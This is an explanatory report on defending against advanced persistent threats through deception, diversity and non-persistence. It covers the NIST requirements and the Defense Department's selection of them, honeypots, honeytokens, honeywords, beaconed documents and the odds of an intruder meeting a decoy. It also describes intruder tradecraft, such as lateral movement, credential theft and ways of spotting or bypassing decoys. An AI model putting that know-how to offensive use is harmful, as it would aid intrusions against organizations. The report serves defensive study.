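# Cyber deception, diversity and non-persistence as defenses against advanced persistent threats

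## What are these defenses, and what kind of intruder are they for?

Cyber deception, diversity and non-persistence are computer defenses for organizations that expect a skilled intruder to get past their outer protections. In deception, the defender sets out fake machines, accounts or data, so that intruders waste effort on them or give themselves away by touching them. Diversity means using different components for the same job, so that one flaw does not defeat them all. Non-persistence means keeping a machine, connection or privilege only as long as someone needs it. NIST, the US standards institute, treats all three as techniques of *cyber resiliency*, the subject of its handbook *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021), by Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues. Practitioners usually cite it as SP 800-160 Volume 2 Revision 1. NIST also asks for measures of this kind in SP 800-172, a set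 of requirements for organizations outside government that hold sensitive federal information.

### The advanced persistent threat

The intruder NIST has in mind is the advanced persistent threat, or APT. Some definitions cover only state actors, but Ross and colleagues define an APT by its conduct, whoever is behind it. An APT has enough expertise and money to create its own openings, over the network, in person or by trickery. It seeks footholds inside the target's systems so that it can steal information, undermine the organization's work, or be in position to do either later. It returns to the same target over a long period and adapts to whatever the defenders do. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025), a draft revision of SP 800-172, adds that an APT tries to avoid detection. Neither definition requires sophisticated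 methods at every step, and an APT will also exploit a missing patch or a careless employee.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, keeps a public catalogue of intruders' behavior called ATT&CK. It sorts their actions into 14 stages, from reconnaissance to impact. Readers need to know only five steps to follow most of the rest of this report.

The first stage is entry. The intruder exploits a flaw in a device that faces the internet, talks a help desk into resetting a password, or takes over access that another group has already gained. Next, the intruder establishes a foothold, a way to keep getting back in, which is typically a small hidden program called a backdoor. The first machine seldom holds what they came for, so they search it for passwords and keys and use those to log in to other machines. This is called lateral movement, and each new machine may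 yield further credentials with wider powers. Between these moves, the intruder works out how the network fits together and where the valuable data sits, a stage that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, describes as trying to "figure out your environment". The last stage is exfiltration, copying the data out of the victim's systems.

Intruders who used a backdoor named BRICKSTORM went through the whole sequence. Google attributes the campaign to a group it tracks as UNC5221 and to closely related clusters, all with suspected links to China. The intruders exploited zero-days (flaws for which no patch yet exists) in network appliances and installed backdoors on appliances that cannot run the usual monitoring software. According to TechRadar's *Under the radar*, organizations often leave such devices out of their asset inventories and central logs. From there the intruders harvested credentials,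 in many cases moved to the VMware servers that host virtual machines, and copied data out while leaving very few traces. They stayed undetected for an average of 393 days.

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly summary of investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, puts the median for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier. That figure covers both spies and criminals, including ransomware gangs, which have to announce themselves to demand payment. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases of North Koreans working as IT staff inside companies. Mandiant (2026) attributes most of the overall rise to these two kinds of case. Even the longer figures are probably too low, since they cover only intrusions that somebody found. Many organizations keep logs for 90 days, so by the time they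 discover an intruder who has been there for a year, they no longer have the record of how that intruder got in.

### Why keeping intruders out is not enough

Persistence alone considerably improves an intruder's odds. If a defender stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping 200 in a row is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. An intruder who tries 200 times therefore has about an 87% chance of getting in at least once. A real APT should do better because it learns from its failures.

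Faster patching can prevent only some intrusions. Kutscher reports that exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32% of intrusions, and estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days. This means that attackers, on average, used a flaw a week before the software's maker released a patch. A few very early cases can pull a mean down, so this does not show that attackers exploit most flaws before a patch exists. When they do, even a defender who installs every patch within an hour is too late. Other intruders do not use software flaws. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving access, was the way in for 11% of the intrusions, and some groups use it on IT help desks to get around multifactor login. Defenders also cannot count on noticing an intrusion quickly. The victim organization found the first evidence itself in 52% of the investigations,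 up from 43% the year before, but nearly half still learned of the intrusion from someone else.

The handbook's argument is more general. Because modern systems are large and complicated, Ross and colleagues assume that a sophisticated adversary will always find some weakness in the software, the people or the supply chain, however good the design. They also assume that the adversary will stay. A defender can rarely be sure of having removed all of an APT, and it may return even after a complete removal. Some hiding places are very hard to inspect, such as the firmware that runs before the operating system starts, the compilers that turn source code into programs, or the design of a chip.

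These defenses supplement prevention. Kutscher judges that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from basic human and systemic failures, which better routine security would address. Ross and colleagues assume ordinary security is already in place, and some of their techniques depend on it. They claim only that it will sometimes fail against this class of intruder, and that the defender should plan for what happens next.

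Planning for an advanced persistent threat means designing as if the intruder were already inside. For each component, the designer asks how far an intruder who controlled it could move, how long they could stay, and how much they could disrupt. The attack surface (the set of points where an attacker can get in or take something out) then includes connections between internal servers, because an intruder may reach them by lateral movement. Ross and colleagues accept that a defender may sacrifice less important systems to protect essential ones, and that sometimes the best available outcome is to slow the intruder down long enough to finish the job at hand.

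Defenses that do not depend on an alarm are also preferable, because if an intruder can go unnoticed for a year, a measure that starts only after someone notices them may start a year late. Ross and colleagues list deception, diversity and non-persistence among the techniques that do not presuppose successful detection. A decoy may well lead to a detection, but the defender puts it in place beforehand. Rebuilding a server every night from a clean copy removes any malware planted in its software during the day, whether or not anyone knew it was there.

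### Cyber resiliency and the three families

Ross and colleagues define cyber resiliency as the ability to meet four goals: anticipating, withstanding, recovering from and adapting to attacks, compromises and other stresses on systems that depend on computing.

To anticipate is to stay prepared, with contingency plans and up-to-date knowledge of who might attack and how. To withstand is to keep essential functions running while the trouble lasts. This goal makes sense even when nobody has detected an attack, since staff may mistake the effects of an APT for user error. To recover is to restore functions during and after the trouble. It is hard to know how far to trust the restored functions, and an intruder may use the confusion of a recovery to set up a new foothold. To adapt is to change the organization's functions, or the systems that support them, as technology, operations and threats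 change.

The goals of cyber resiliency are meant to protect the organization's mission, and information matters to the extent that the mission needs it. Zero trust, a related approach in which no user or device gets access merely by being inside the network, aims instead to prevent unauthorized access to data and services. Both approaches assume that threats exist inside the network.

NIST lists 14 techniques for reaching the goals. They include familiar measures such as monitoring, backups and restricting privileges, as well as deception, diversity and non-persistence, the subjects of this report.

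Deception covers misleading the adversary, hiding critical assets from them, and exposing assets that the defender has secretly marked. For example, a defender can leave a fake password on a server and watch for anyone who tries to use it. Ross and colleagues divide deception into four approaches, according to whether the defender conceals or reveals something and whether that thing is true or false. Obfuscation conceals facts, as encryption does. Disinformation reveals fictions, such as the fake password. Misdirection conceals fictions, in that the intruder works inside a false environment without knowing it. Tainting reveals facts by letting out real-looking data with a hidden feature that reports back or makes the data recognizable later. This scheme is broader than everyday usage, since few people would call encryption a deception.

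Diversity means using different components to avoid common-mode failures, in which several components fail together for the same reason. A company might run some of its critical servers on Windows and others on Linux, so that malware written for one cannot take down both. The differences can also be in a program's design or compiled form, the source of a piece of information, the communication path or the supplier.

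Non-persistence means creating resources as they are needed or keeping them only for a limited time. For example, an administrator's connection to a sensitive server might close automatically after ten idle minutes, so an intruder can't use it overnight. Defenders can also refresh services from a clean copy and delete information after use.

Diversity and non-persistence also help against accidents, while deception works only against an opponent who can be misled. All three can complicate monitoring. Rebuilding a server, for example, erases traces of an intrusion unless someone has copied the logs elsewhere.

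### What the defenses should do to an intruder

Ross and colleagues compare these measures by their intended effects on the adversary. They identify five broad effects and split them into 15 finer ones. They do not assign one effect to each family, but their examples cluster clearly enough to support the last column of this table.

| Effect | What the defender wants | Finer effects | Family that mainly aims at it |
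|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | The intruder goes after the wrong things, or gives up | Deter, divert, deceive | Deception |
| Preclude | The attack has no impact | Expunge, preempt, negate | Non-persistence |
| Impede | Doing harm takes more time or effort, or achieves less | Contain, degrade, delay, exert | Diversity |
| Limit | The damage is shorter or smaller | Shorten, reduce | Non-persistence, in part |
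| Expose | The intruder loses the advantage of stealth | Detect, scrutinize, reveal | Deception |

Deception can be used to redirect intruders or to expose them, and these aims conflict somewhat. A defender who wants to redirect an intruder tries to keep them among the decoys for as long as possible, while one who wants to expose them may need only a single touch to raise an alarm. In NIST's 2021 handbook, decoys mostly serve to divert and deceive, whereas Ross and Pillitteri's 2025 NIST draft labels the requirement for decoys with "detect" and "reduce" and leaves out redirection. NIST published the final version in May 2026, and its announcement lists the new mappings to adversary effects among the main changes.

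A typical example of diversity is an organization that runs several browsers and operating systems. Malware for one of them compromises only some of the machines, leaving enough for the organization to keep working. The intruder can still compromise the rest, but has to prepare a separate attack for each kind. Small automatic variations between copies of a program can sometimes stop the malware from working at all. Non-persistence includes refreshing software from a good copy, which removes what the intruder planted, and closing unneeded connections, which prevents attacks through them. Keeping connections and services short-lived also limits how long an intruder can use them after a successful attack.

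The families also differ in which part of the risk they reduce. In the handbook's analysis, deception lowers the chance of an attack and the chance that it does harm, but not the size of the harm. Diversity lowers the chance and size of the harm, but not the chance of an attack. Non-persistence can lower all three. The families also differ in how early they can act. The handbook lists planted false information as a possible countermeasure to every reconnaissance technique in MITRE's catalogue, but doesn't list non-persistence for any of them. All three families help little while the intruder is gathering tools, accounts and servers for the attack, mostly outside the defender's systems. The handbook lists false information against one of the seven techniques in this stage, and neither diversity nor non-persistence against any.

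Ross and colleagues caution that a defender can reduce risk but not eliminate it, so nobody should assume that any of the effects is complete, even those whose names suggest it, such as negate, detect and expunge. They also do not measure how large a given effect on an APT would be, because that depends on the particular system, the organization and how its staff set up the defense. Much of their analysis rests on "candidate mitigations", which engineers derived by reasoning, whereas the mitigations in MITRE's catalogue come from observed attacks. For reconnaissance, every entry that involves deception or diversity is a candidate mitigation.

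## What do the NIST requirements ask for, and who must meet them?

SP 800-172 protects one kind of data, controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not classified but which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires its holders to safeguard. Federal contractors handle a lot of it, for example when they process security clearances or develop weapons systems. The National Archives keeps a public registry of the recognized categories. A company's own secrets, such as the weights of an AI model, are not CUI merely because they are valuable.

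NIST's baseline for contractors who hold CUI is SP 800-171. In the 2021 edition of SP 800-172, Ross and Pillitteri explain that this baseline was never meant to stop an APT. SP 800-172 therefore adds "enhanced" requirements for CUI that belongs to a critical program or a high value asset, since an APT is more likely to go after it. Their 2025 draft assumes that the contractor already satisfies SP 800-171.

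### Who has to comply

A requirement in SP 800-172 binds a contractor only when a federal agency writes it into a contract, grant or other agreement. The agency decides which programs and assets are important enough to need the added protection, and which requirements to select. In the 2026 edition, Ross and Pillitteri state that they do not expect agencies to select every requirement. Organizations without such an agreement, including most companies, can follow the publication voluntarily.

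Contractors can keep costs down by moving the sensitive CUI into a separate part of the network, behind firewalls or on separate hardware. The enhanced requirements then apply only to that part and whatever protects it. The 2025 draft extends them to components that offer a direct attack path to the protected ones, for instance because the two accept each other's logins. This matters against intruders who rely on lateral movement.

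Many of the requirements also contain blanks, which NIST calls *organization-defined parameters*, for details such as a number, a list of machines or a method. Once someone fills in a blank, the value becomes part of the requirement. In 2021, Ross and Pillitteri expected the agency to set these values in the contract. Under the 2025 draft, if no agency does so, the contractor must choose them itself. NIST sets none of them. Each requirement comes with about a page of discussion and examples, which a contractor does not have to follow.

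### The 2021 requirements

Five requirements in the 2021 edition cover deception, diversity and non-persistence, along with the related idea of keeping a system unpredictable.

**Diversity (3.13.1e).** The contractor must create diversity in certain components to limit how far malicious code can spread. The requirement leaves the list of components blank and doesn't specify how different they must be. Ross and Pillitteri do not expect contractors to run several versions of every operating system and application. They note that many organizations already have some diversity for other reasons. For example, some use different antivirus products in different parts of the network because the makers release updates at different times. They also give the example of address space layout randomization, which varies where the parts of a program sit in memory. Mainstream operating systems do this by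 default, so on a lenient reading a contractor could meet the requirement without changing anything. Diversity beyond this is harder to achieve, and Ross and Pillitteri concede that smaller organizations may find it impractical and that the additional products may have flaws of their own.

**Unpredictability (3.13.2e).** The contractor makes changes that introduce "a degree of unpredictability into operations", and the blank covers which changes, how often and in which systems. Staff might do routine jobs at different times of day, rotate their roles, or shorten the life of login credentials by random amounts. The reasoning is that intruders plan around what they expect to find, so an unexpected change may make them hesitate, make mistakes or become easier to detect. The permitted changes differ greatly in how much they would hinder an intruder. Moving the nightly backup from one o'clock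 to three would hardly affect someone who already has an administrator's password, but making that password expire early might lock them out.

**Deception (3.13.3e).** The contractor must use technical and procedural means "to confuse and mislead adversaries", but the requirement leaves those means blank for the contract to specify. Ross and Pillitteri suggest misdirection, tainting and disinformation, three of the four deception approaches in NIST's handbook. Disinformation can include not only fake passwords but also false CUI mixed in with the real documents, so that a thief can't rely on anything stolen and has less reason to steal more. Because an engineer could mistake a false drawing for a real one, the discussion calls for coordination with the federal agency and a plan to keep the false documents away from authorized users.

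**Relocation (3.13.5e).** The contractor distributes and relocates system functions or resources; the requirement leaves blanks for which ones and how often. Security researchers call this *moving target defense*. Work might shift from one virtual machine to another, or network addresses might change, so that an intruder's map of the network goes out of date. An intruder who has to search again may also reveal some of their methods. The contractor can instead split data across several machines, so that a thief who copies the contents of one doesn't get all of it. These changes also make more work for defenders, who need updated tools and training to manage them.

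**Refresh (3.14.4e).** The contractor must refresh systems and components "from a known, trusted state", with blanks again for which ones and how often. A full refresh of a machine means reinstalling the firmware, operating system and applications from a trusted source, then reapplying patches and settings and restoring the data. Ross and Pillitteri give no figure for how often to do this, but say it should be often enough to keep an attack from spreading or having its intended effect, and not so often that the system becomes unstable.

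How much a refresh can achieve depends largely on the interval between refreshes. If an intruder compromises a machine at a random moment, the average wait until the next refresh is half the interval. That is 12 hours for nightly refreshes and about 182 days for yearly ones, which is longer than the 122-day median dwell time that Mandiant reports for espionage. Requirement 3.14.4e leaves the interval blank, so a contractor could fill in either one and truthfully report having met the requirement.

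### Revision 3 splits them up

NIST released the final version of Revision 3 on 13 May 2026, replacing the 2021 edition. It skipped Revisions 1 and 2 to match the numbering of SP 800-171. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), counts 80 new requirements, 12 withdrawn and 12 significantly changed. The 2021 edition had 35 requirements in total. Much of the new material concerns purchasing and the supply chain.

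In the draft, Ross and Pillitteri say that one aim of the revision was to make the requirements more specific, to remove ambiguity and clarify what an assessor should examine. The table shows how the five requirements changed, matching old to new by subject. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue that matches security standards to one another, reproduces the final names and wording.

| 2021 requirement | Item in Revision 3 | What the contractor must do | What is left blank |
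|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity (3.13.1e) | Heterogeneity (03.13.01E) | Use a diverse set of information technologies | Which components |
| Diversity (3.13.1e) | Virtualization Techniques (03.13.07E) | Use virtualization to run varied operating systems and applications, and change them | How often |
| Unpredictability (3.13.2e) | Randomness (03.13.02E) | Introduce randomness into operations and assets | Which techniques |
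| Deception (3.13.3e) | Concealment and Misdirection (03.13.03E) | Mislead adversaries | Which techniques |
| Deception (3.13.3e) | Decoys (03.13.08E) | Include components designed to be attacked, in order to detect, deflect and analyze attacks | Nothing |
| Deception (3.13.3e) | Tainting (03.14.16E) | Embed data or capabilities that show whether CUI has left improperly | Which systems |
| Relocation (3.13.5e) | Change Processing and Storage Locations (03.13.05E) | Move processing or storage, at set or random intervals | What to move, and when |
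| Refresh (3.14.4e) | Refresh From Trusted Sources (03.14.04E) | Take the software and data for a refresh from trusted sources | Which sources |
| Refresh (3.14.4e) | Non-Persistent System Components and Services (03.14.15E) | Start components from a known state and end them after each session or at set intervals | Which components, and when to end them |

The September 2025 draft also lists an item called Supplier Diversity, which extends diversity to a contractor's suppliers.

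The split makes the biggest difference to deception. Under the 2021 wording, an agency that wanted decoys had to write them into the blank, and a contractor filling it in alone could choose another form of deception. An agency can now select Decoys. It is the only item in the table without a blank, but it does not specify how many decoys there should be, where they should go or how convincing they must be. Read literally, one neglected honeypot would satisfy it. In the draft's discussion, Ross and Pillitteri add the condition that the contractor isolate the decoys so that malicious code caught in them cannot infect real systems.

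Tainting also becomes a separate option, and the draft explains how it could work. In the passive form, the contractor adds false names and email addresses to an internal database. A message sent to one of those addresses shows that someone has taken the data, because the sender should not have the address. The contractor can also hide a distinctive pattern in a file to make it recognizable if it turns up in public. In the active form, the data contains software that "calls home" when someone opens it, which may also reveal where the stolen copy is and how it got there.

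In 2021, item 3.14.4e required the contractor to refresh systems. The draft moves that duty to 03.14.15E, while 03.14.04E now covers only where the clean copies come from, such as read-only media or offline storage. An agency that updated an old contract by carrying over the numbers would therefore specify the source of refreshes without requiring any. A further item, Non-Persistent Information (03.14.05E), requires the contractor to refresh data on a schedule or generate it on demand, and to delete it when it is no longer needed.

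The draft also discusses drawbacks more openly. Ross and Pillitteri warn that both heterogeneity and misdirection add complexity and management overhead, which in the case of heterogeneity could lead to mistakes and unauthorized configurations. They suggest virtual machines as a compromise, because swapping a virtual operating system takes less work than swapping a real one. Virtualization can also disguise a system, so that an intruder sees a variety of platforms without the contractor having to buy them.

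### What the Defense Department took

The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires defense contractors to show that they protect CUI, has been the largest test of whether anyone would make these requirements compulsory. Level 3, the highest, is for work where an APT is a particular concern. According to *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, a company seeking Level 3 must first hold a Level 2 certificate, then implement 24 requirements from the February 2021 edition of SP 800-172 and pass an assessment by a government center.

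None of the five requirements on diversity, unpredictability, deception, relocation and refresh is among the 24. All five come from two of the publication's families, "system and communications protection" and "system and information integrity", and the Department did take other items from both. From the first family it kept only isolation, which means separating important systems from the rest by physical or logical barriers. That family had five requirements in 2021, so the Department left out every one except isolation. From the second it kept three:

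- checking that essential software is unaltered, for example by means of cryptographic signatures
- bringing specialized equipment, such as industrial controls and internet-connected devices, under the same protections or moving it to separate networks
- using outside information about current threats to guide intrusion detection and the search for hidden intruders.

The omission is weak evidence that the five are ineffective, because the 24 also leave out measures that few security engineers would call ineffective, such as continuous monitoring for suspicious behavior and requiring two people to approve a critical action. Cost may have played a part, given NIST's remarks about small organizations and overhead. Difficulty of assessment may have too, because an inspector can check whether a firewall separates two networks but would struggle to check whether an adversary is confused. A later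 section discusses what the selection implies for an organization's priorities.

CMMC Level 3 still uses the 2021 text, although NIST has replaced it with Revision 3, because the Department has said that it will need further rulemaking to update the CMMC requirements. Other agencies can already write the Decoys or Tainting requirements into a contract if the data is sensitive enough.

### Expected effects are hypotheses

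Both the 2021 edition of SP 800-172 and the 2025 draft label each requirement with its potential effects on the adversary, such as "delay" or "detect". NIST does not claim that every requirement has a record of success. MITRE, two of whose researchers helped write the 2021 edition, has mapped the underlying controls to the attacker techniques in its ATT&CK catalogue, and it treats the expected effects in that mapping as testable hypotheses. An entry that links a decoy to a lateral movement technique therefore records an engineer's reasoning about what the decoy should do, and doesn't show that anyone has tested it.

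The effect labels have also changed. In 2021, Ross and Pillitteri gave the diversity requirement eight of the finer effects, including "deter", "degrade" and "delay". Their 2025 draft lists four for Heterogeneity, and none of those three is among them. Refreshing systems also had eight effects in 2021. Its two successors in the draft have four between them, and the missing ones include "expunge", the removal of what an intruder has planted, which might seem the main point of a refresh. The discussions of these items cite no experiment that would explain the changes. Some may reflect the narrower wording or a decision to use fewer labels, but an edit would not normally remove an effect that had been measured.

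In the draft's notes to reviewers, NIST cites recent threat intelligence and "empirical data from cyber-attacks" among its reasons for adding new requirements. Such data can show what intruders do, and so where a defense is needed. Testing whether a given defense stops them requires a comparison. For decoys, this means comparing intruders in a network that has them with similar intruders in one that does not, and measuring how far they get, how long they take and how soon the defenders notice.

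## How do honeypots and honeytokens expose an intruder?

No customer or employee has any reason to use a decoy, so anyone who touches it is either an intruder or someone who has made a mistake. The defender only needs to notice the contact, without having to recognize the intruder's tools or methods.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on decoys in September 2026, with reasoning similar to NIST's. The agency expects that intruders will eventually get a foothold, according to *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* (Zorz, 2026). It presents decoys as a complement to zero trust, according to *CISA Releases Cyber Decoy Guidance to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Defenses* (Arghire, 2026).

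### Why a decoy raises few false alarms

Most intrusion detectors search large volumes of ordinary activity for signs of trouble. Suppose an organization's computers record a million events a day, and an intruder causes ten of them. A detector that flags 90% of the intruder's events and 0.1% of the innocent ones would raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would point to the intruder. At ten minutes per alert, checking one day's alerts would take about 168 hours.

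Axelsson (1999) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the detector and forget how rare intrusions are. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Here I means that an event belongs to an intrusion and A means that it sets off an alarm. When only a few events in 100,000 belong to an intrusion, the false-alarm term in the denominator dominates, and a better detection rate hardly helps. Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. At a rate of 0.1%, and counting ten records as one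 event, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson expected that people would ignore the alarms by that point.

A decoy avoids most of this problem because almost none of the million daily events involve it. Suppose that staff touch a decoy by accident twice a year and an intruder touches it once in five years. Only one alarm in eleven, or about 9%, is then real. That is still a poor rate, but eleven alarms in five years are few enough to investigate each one properly. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes decoy alerts as high-confidence, which is true where accidents are rarer than intrusions. Elsewhere, the main advantage of decoys is that they produce so few alerts.

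### The first traps

In August 1986, an intruder broke into computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. The staff let him continue so they could trace him, but his connections were too short for telephone technicians to trace him beyond a particular German city. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes the bait the staff set to keep him connected longer. They wrote memos full of invented facts and government jargon about computers for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defense program. Only the files' owner and the system manager had permission to read them, so anyone else who did must have gained access privileges illicitly. The staff also set alarms to show who had opened the files. The intruder spent more than an hour reading the memos, and the technicians completed the trace.

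The files also included form letters offering further documents by mail from a secretary who did not exist. A few months later, Stoll's team learned that someone in the United States had written to her, asking to join the mailing list and requesting classified information. Nobody could have known her name without seeing the files, so the stolen text must have traveled from Germany to a contact in America. NIST would now call this technique tainting.

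*An Evening with Berferd* describes a similar case at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1991. Cheswick had added fake services to the company's internet gateway, including one that appeared to have a well-known security hole in its mail program. Anyone who tried to use the hole unknowingly sent Cheswick the text of their commands. There was also a bogus password file, whose passwords, once cracked, read "why are you wasting your time". An intruder he nicknamed Berferd asked the mail program for the password file, and Cheswick sent the bogus one. When Berferd came back, Cheswick spent an evening imitating a slow, badly run computer by hand, inventing its replies as he typed.

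### Honeypots

A low-interaction honeypot imitates the outside of a machine with no working system behind it. It has a network address, answers connections and may show a login screen. Any attempt to connect can alert the organization's security team and give them the address it came from. If that address belongs to an accountant's laptop, the team knows to look there for the intruder's foothold.

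A high-interaction honeypot is a full working system, often with deliberate weaknesses, that the intruder can break into and use. It can also raise an alarm at the first connection. Software on the honeypot, or on a separate machine that watches its traffic, records what the intruder types and which tools they bring, so that analysts can study the intruder. Ferguson-Walter notes that keeping such a system safe, realistic, interesting and up to date is too expensive for many networks. Simple decoys and honeytokens are cheaper because they only have to give a warning.

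In a pilot with 121 organizations and 14 suppliers, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that suppliers do not use these words consistently, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. The NCSC calls anything meant only to detect contact a *tripwire*, and reserves "honeypot" for systems that let defenders observe an intruder at work. A buyer should therefore ask what a product lets an intruder do.

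### Fake credentials and access keys

Lateral movement depends on stolen passwords and keys, so intruders have good reason to try any they find. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) cites a 2023 search of public code repositories that found 1,681 working credentials, which gave access to 723 organizations. A defender can leave a fake key in a settings file or a fake password in an administrator's script for an intruder to try.

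A fake credential raises an alarm when someone tries to use it. The service that checks it, such as a company login server or a cloud provider, must record the attempt, and the defender must make sure the record reaches the security team. This works even if the intruder copies the credential and tries it months later from another country, but an intruder who copies it and never tries it remains unnoticed.

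Administrators can also create accounts for employees who do not exist and treat any login to them as an alarm. Juels and Rivest (2013) point out in *Honeywords* that an intruder may be able to tell the fake usernames from the real ones, perhaps just by checking the staff directory. They propose adding decoy passwords to the accounts of real users instead.

### Honeywords

A well-run system stores a *hash* of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file of hashes can still guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. A login with a password found this way looks exactly like a normal login.

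Juels and Rivest suggest storing several hashes for each user, typically 20. One comes from the real password and the other 19 from invented passwords, which they call honeywords. The login server doesn't know which hash is the real one. A separate, specially protected computer called the *honeychecker* stores only its position in the list. A login then works as follows:

1. The server hashes the password that someone has typed and looks for the result among the user's 20 hashes.
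2. If there is no match, the server refuses the login, as with any wrong password.
3. If the hash matches, say, the seventh in the list, the server sends the username and the number 7 to the honeychecker.
4. The honeychecker compares 7 with the position it has stored. If they are the same, the login is genuine. If they differ, someone has used a honeyword, and the honeychecker alerts an administrator.

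A thief who recovers all 20 passwords and picks one at random has a 95% chance of choosing a honeyword and raising the alarm. This assumes that the honeywords look as plausible as the real password. If the 19 honeywords are random strings and the real password is a pet's name followed by a year, the thief will know which to choose. But Juels and Rivest argue that even a 25% chance of detection could be enough to reveal that someone is exploiting a stolen file. At those odds, a thief who tried ten accounts would have about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of setting off at least one alarm.

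The honeychecker holds no passwords, so a thief who steals only its list of positions cannot log in as anyone. Honeywords add no protection if the thief steals both the list and the password file. To make this less likely, Juels and Rivest suggest having different administrators run the two computers that store them, or running different operating systems on those computers, which is a small application of diversity.

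Honeywords are designed to catch a thief who has stolen the password file but has no lasting control of the login server. This matters for advanced persistent threats because an intruder with a foothold on that server could record passwords as people type them, without having to guess which of the 20 stored passwords was real.

### Marked documents

A document that contacts a server when opened, as in the active form of tainting, is also called a *beaconed* document. It can contain a hidden link to a tiny image on the server, which the reader's software requests on opening the file. The alarm goes to whoever runs that server, either the defender or a company that provides the service. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ways this fails. The thief may read the document offline or through an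 anonymous connection, or pass it through a service that strips out links and other active content.

One proposal is to hide an identifier in a document's text. The defender can replace ordinary spaces with others that look the same, insert zero-width characters, or swap Latin letters for identical-looking ones from another alphabet. This is meant to catch an intruder who uploads stolen files to a commercial AI service to find what is valuable in them. A filter at the AI company would check each upload and block or flag any that contain an identifier before the model reads them. The AI company would receive the alarm first and have to pass it on to the document's owner.

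In tests, Raz and colleagues recovered every identifier after ordinary handling and routine cleaning of the text. When they generated fake documents in which word choice carried part of the mark, they still recovered 97% of identifiers after deliberate edits to remove them, although combining the methods badly reduced this to zero. The scheme also depends on the cooperation of AI companies, because an intruder who runs a downloadable model on their own hardware bypasses the filter.

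Ross and colleagues also describe a bolder aim for tainting, which is to make stolen material identify the thieves "or even harm them". Marking an AI model's files raises separate problems, because they are mostly numbers and have no text in which to hide an address.

### Misdirection into a sandbox

In misdirection, the defender sends the intruder to a *sandbox*, an environment closed off from the real systems, often after another decoy raises an alarm. In the honeyword scheme, for instance, the system can accept a honeyword, log the intruder in to a honeypot and silently alert an administrator. The login appears successful to the intruder, and the administrator can watch what they do next without putting real data at risk.

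The defender can also plant clues that lead an intruder to the sandbox. The NCSC calls these clues *breadcrumbs*, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC collects evidence on cyber deception*. A breadcrumb might be a saved connection on a real laptop that points to a decoy server.

Cheswick grew tired of imitating a computer by hand, so he built an early sandbox called the "Jail", which confined a visitor to one part of a machine's file system. His group connected the accounts "berferd" and "guest" to it, removed programs that would have revealed the deception, and added silly and tempting files. The Jail kept separate logs of everything the visitor typed and everything he saw. Cheswick did not find it very convincing, but the intruder, known as Berferd, seemed to attribute its oddities to a strange gateway. A more patient intruder might not make that mistake. Ross and colleagues note that commercial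 products can now create and maintain a whole decoy network, but that defenders still have to keep it current and analyze what intruders do there.

### How likely is an intruder to meet a decoy?

All of these alarms depend on contact. Suppose an intruder knows nothing about a network and probes five different machines at random. If 50 of its 100 machines are decoys, the chance that all five are real is

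(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 2.8%

so the intruder meets at least one decoy about 97% of the time. Researchers used this proportion in the Tularosa Study, an experiment with more than 130 professional hackers that Ferguson-Walter describes. They added 50 decoys to a network of 50 real machines.

Few organizations would install a decoy for every real machine. If one with 100 real machines adds five decoys, the chance of missing them all in five probes is

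(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ÷ (105 × 104 × 103 × 102 × 101) ≈ 78%

and the chance of meeting one is only about 22%. The intruder would have to probe 14 machines before detection became more likely than not. A careless intruder who scans the entire network will still hit all five decoys within minutes.

These figures also show that silence from a few decoys is weak evidence that no intruder is present. Suppose a security team sees a 10% chance that an intruder has already probed five machines. If no alarm has gone off, having five decoys among 105 machines lowers that estimate only to about 8%, while having 50 decoys among 100 machines would lower it to about 0.3%. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics as the key to combating hackers* includes a warning that decoys can create a false sense of security, as a few silent ones would.

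Real intruders do not choose at random. One who has valid credentials and already knows which server holds the data can log in to it directly without meeting any decoys. Placing honeytokens on the machines that such an intruder is likely to pass through can improve the odds of detection, but only if the intruder needs credentials from those machines. If each machine on the route holds four real credentials and one fake, and the intruder tries one at random from each of five machines, the chance of using at least one fake is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

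### How decoys fail

**Intruders may recognize the decoys.** A honeypot may respond slightly differently from the software it imitates, or a fake account may show no past activity. Checking for such signs is called *fingerprinting*. Gans cites a 2018 study by Vetterl and Clayton that identified 7,605 honeypots across the internet this way.

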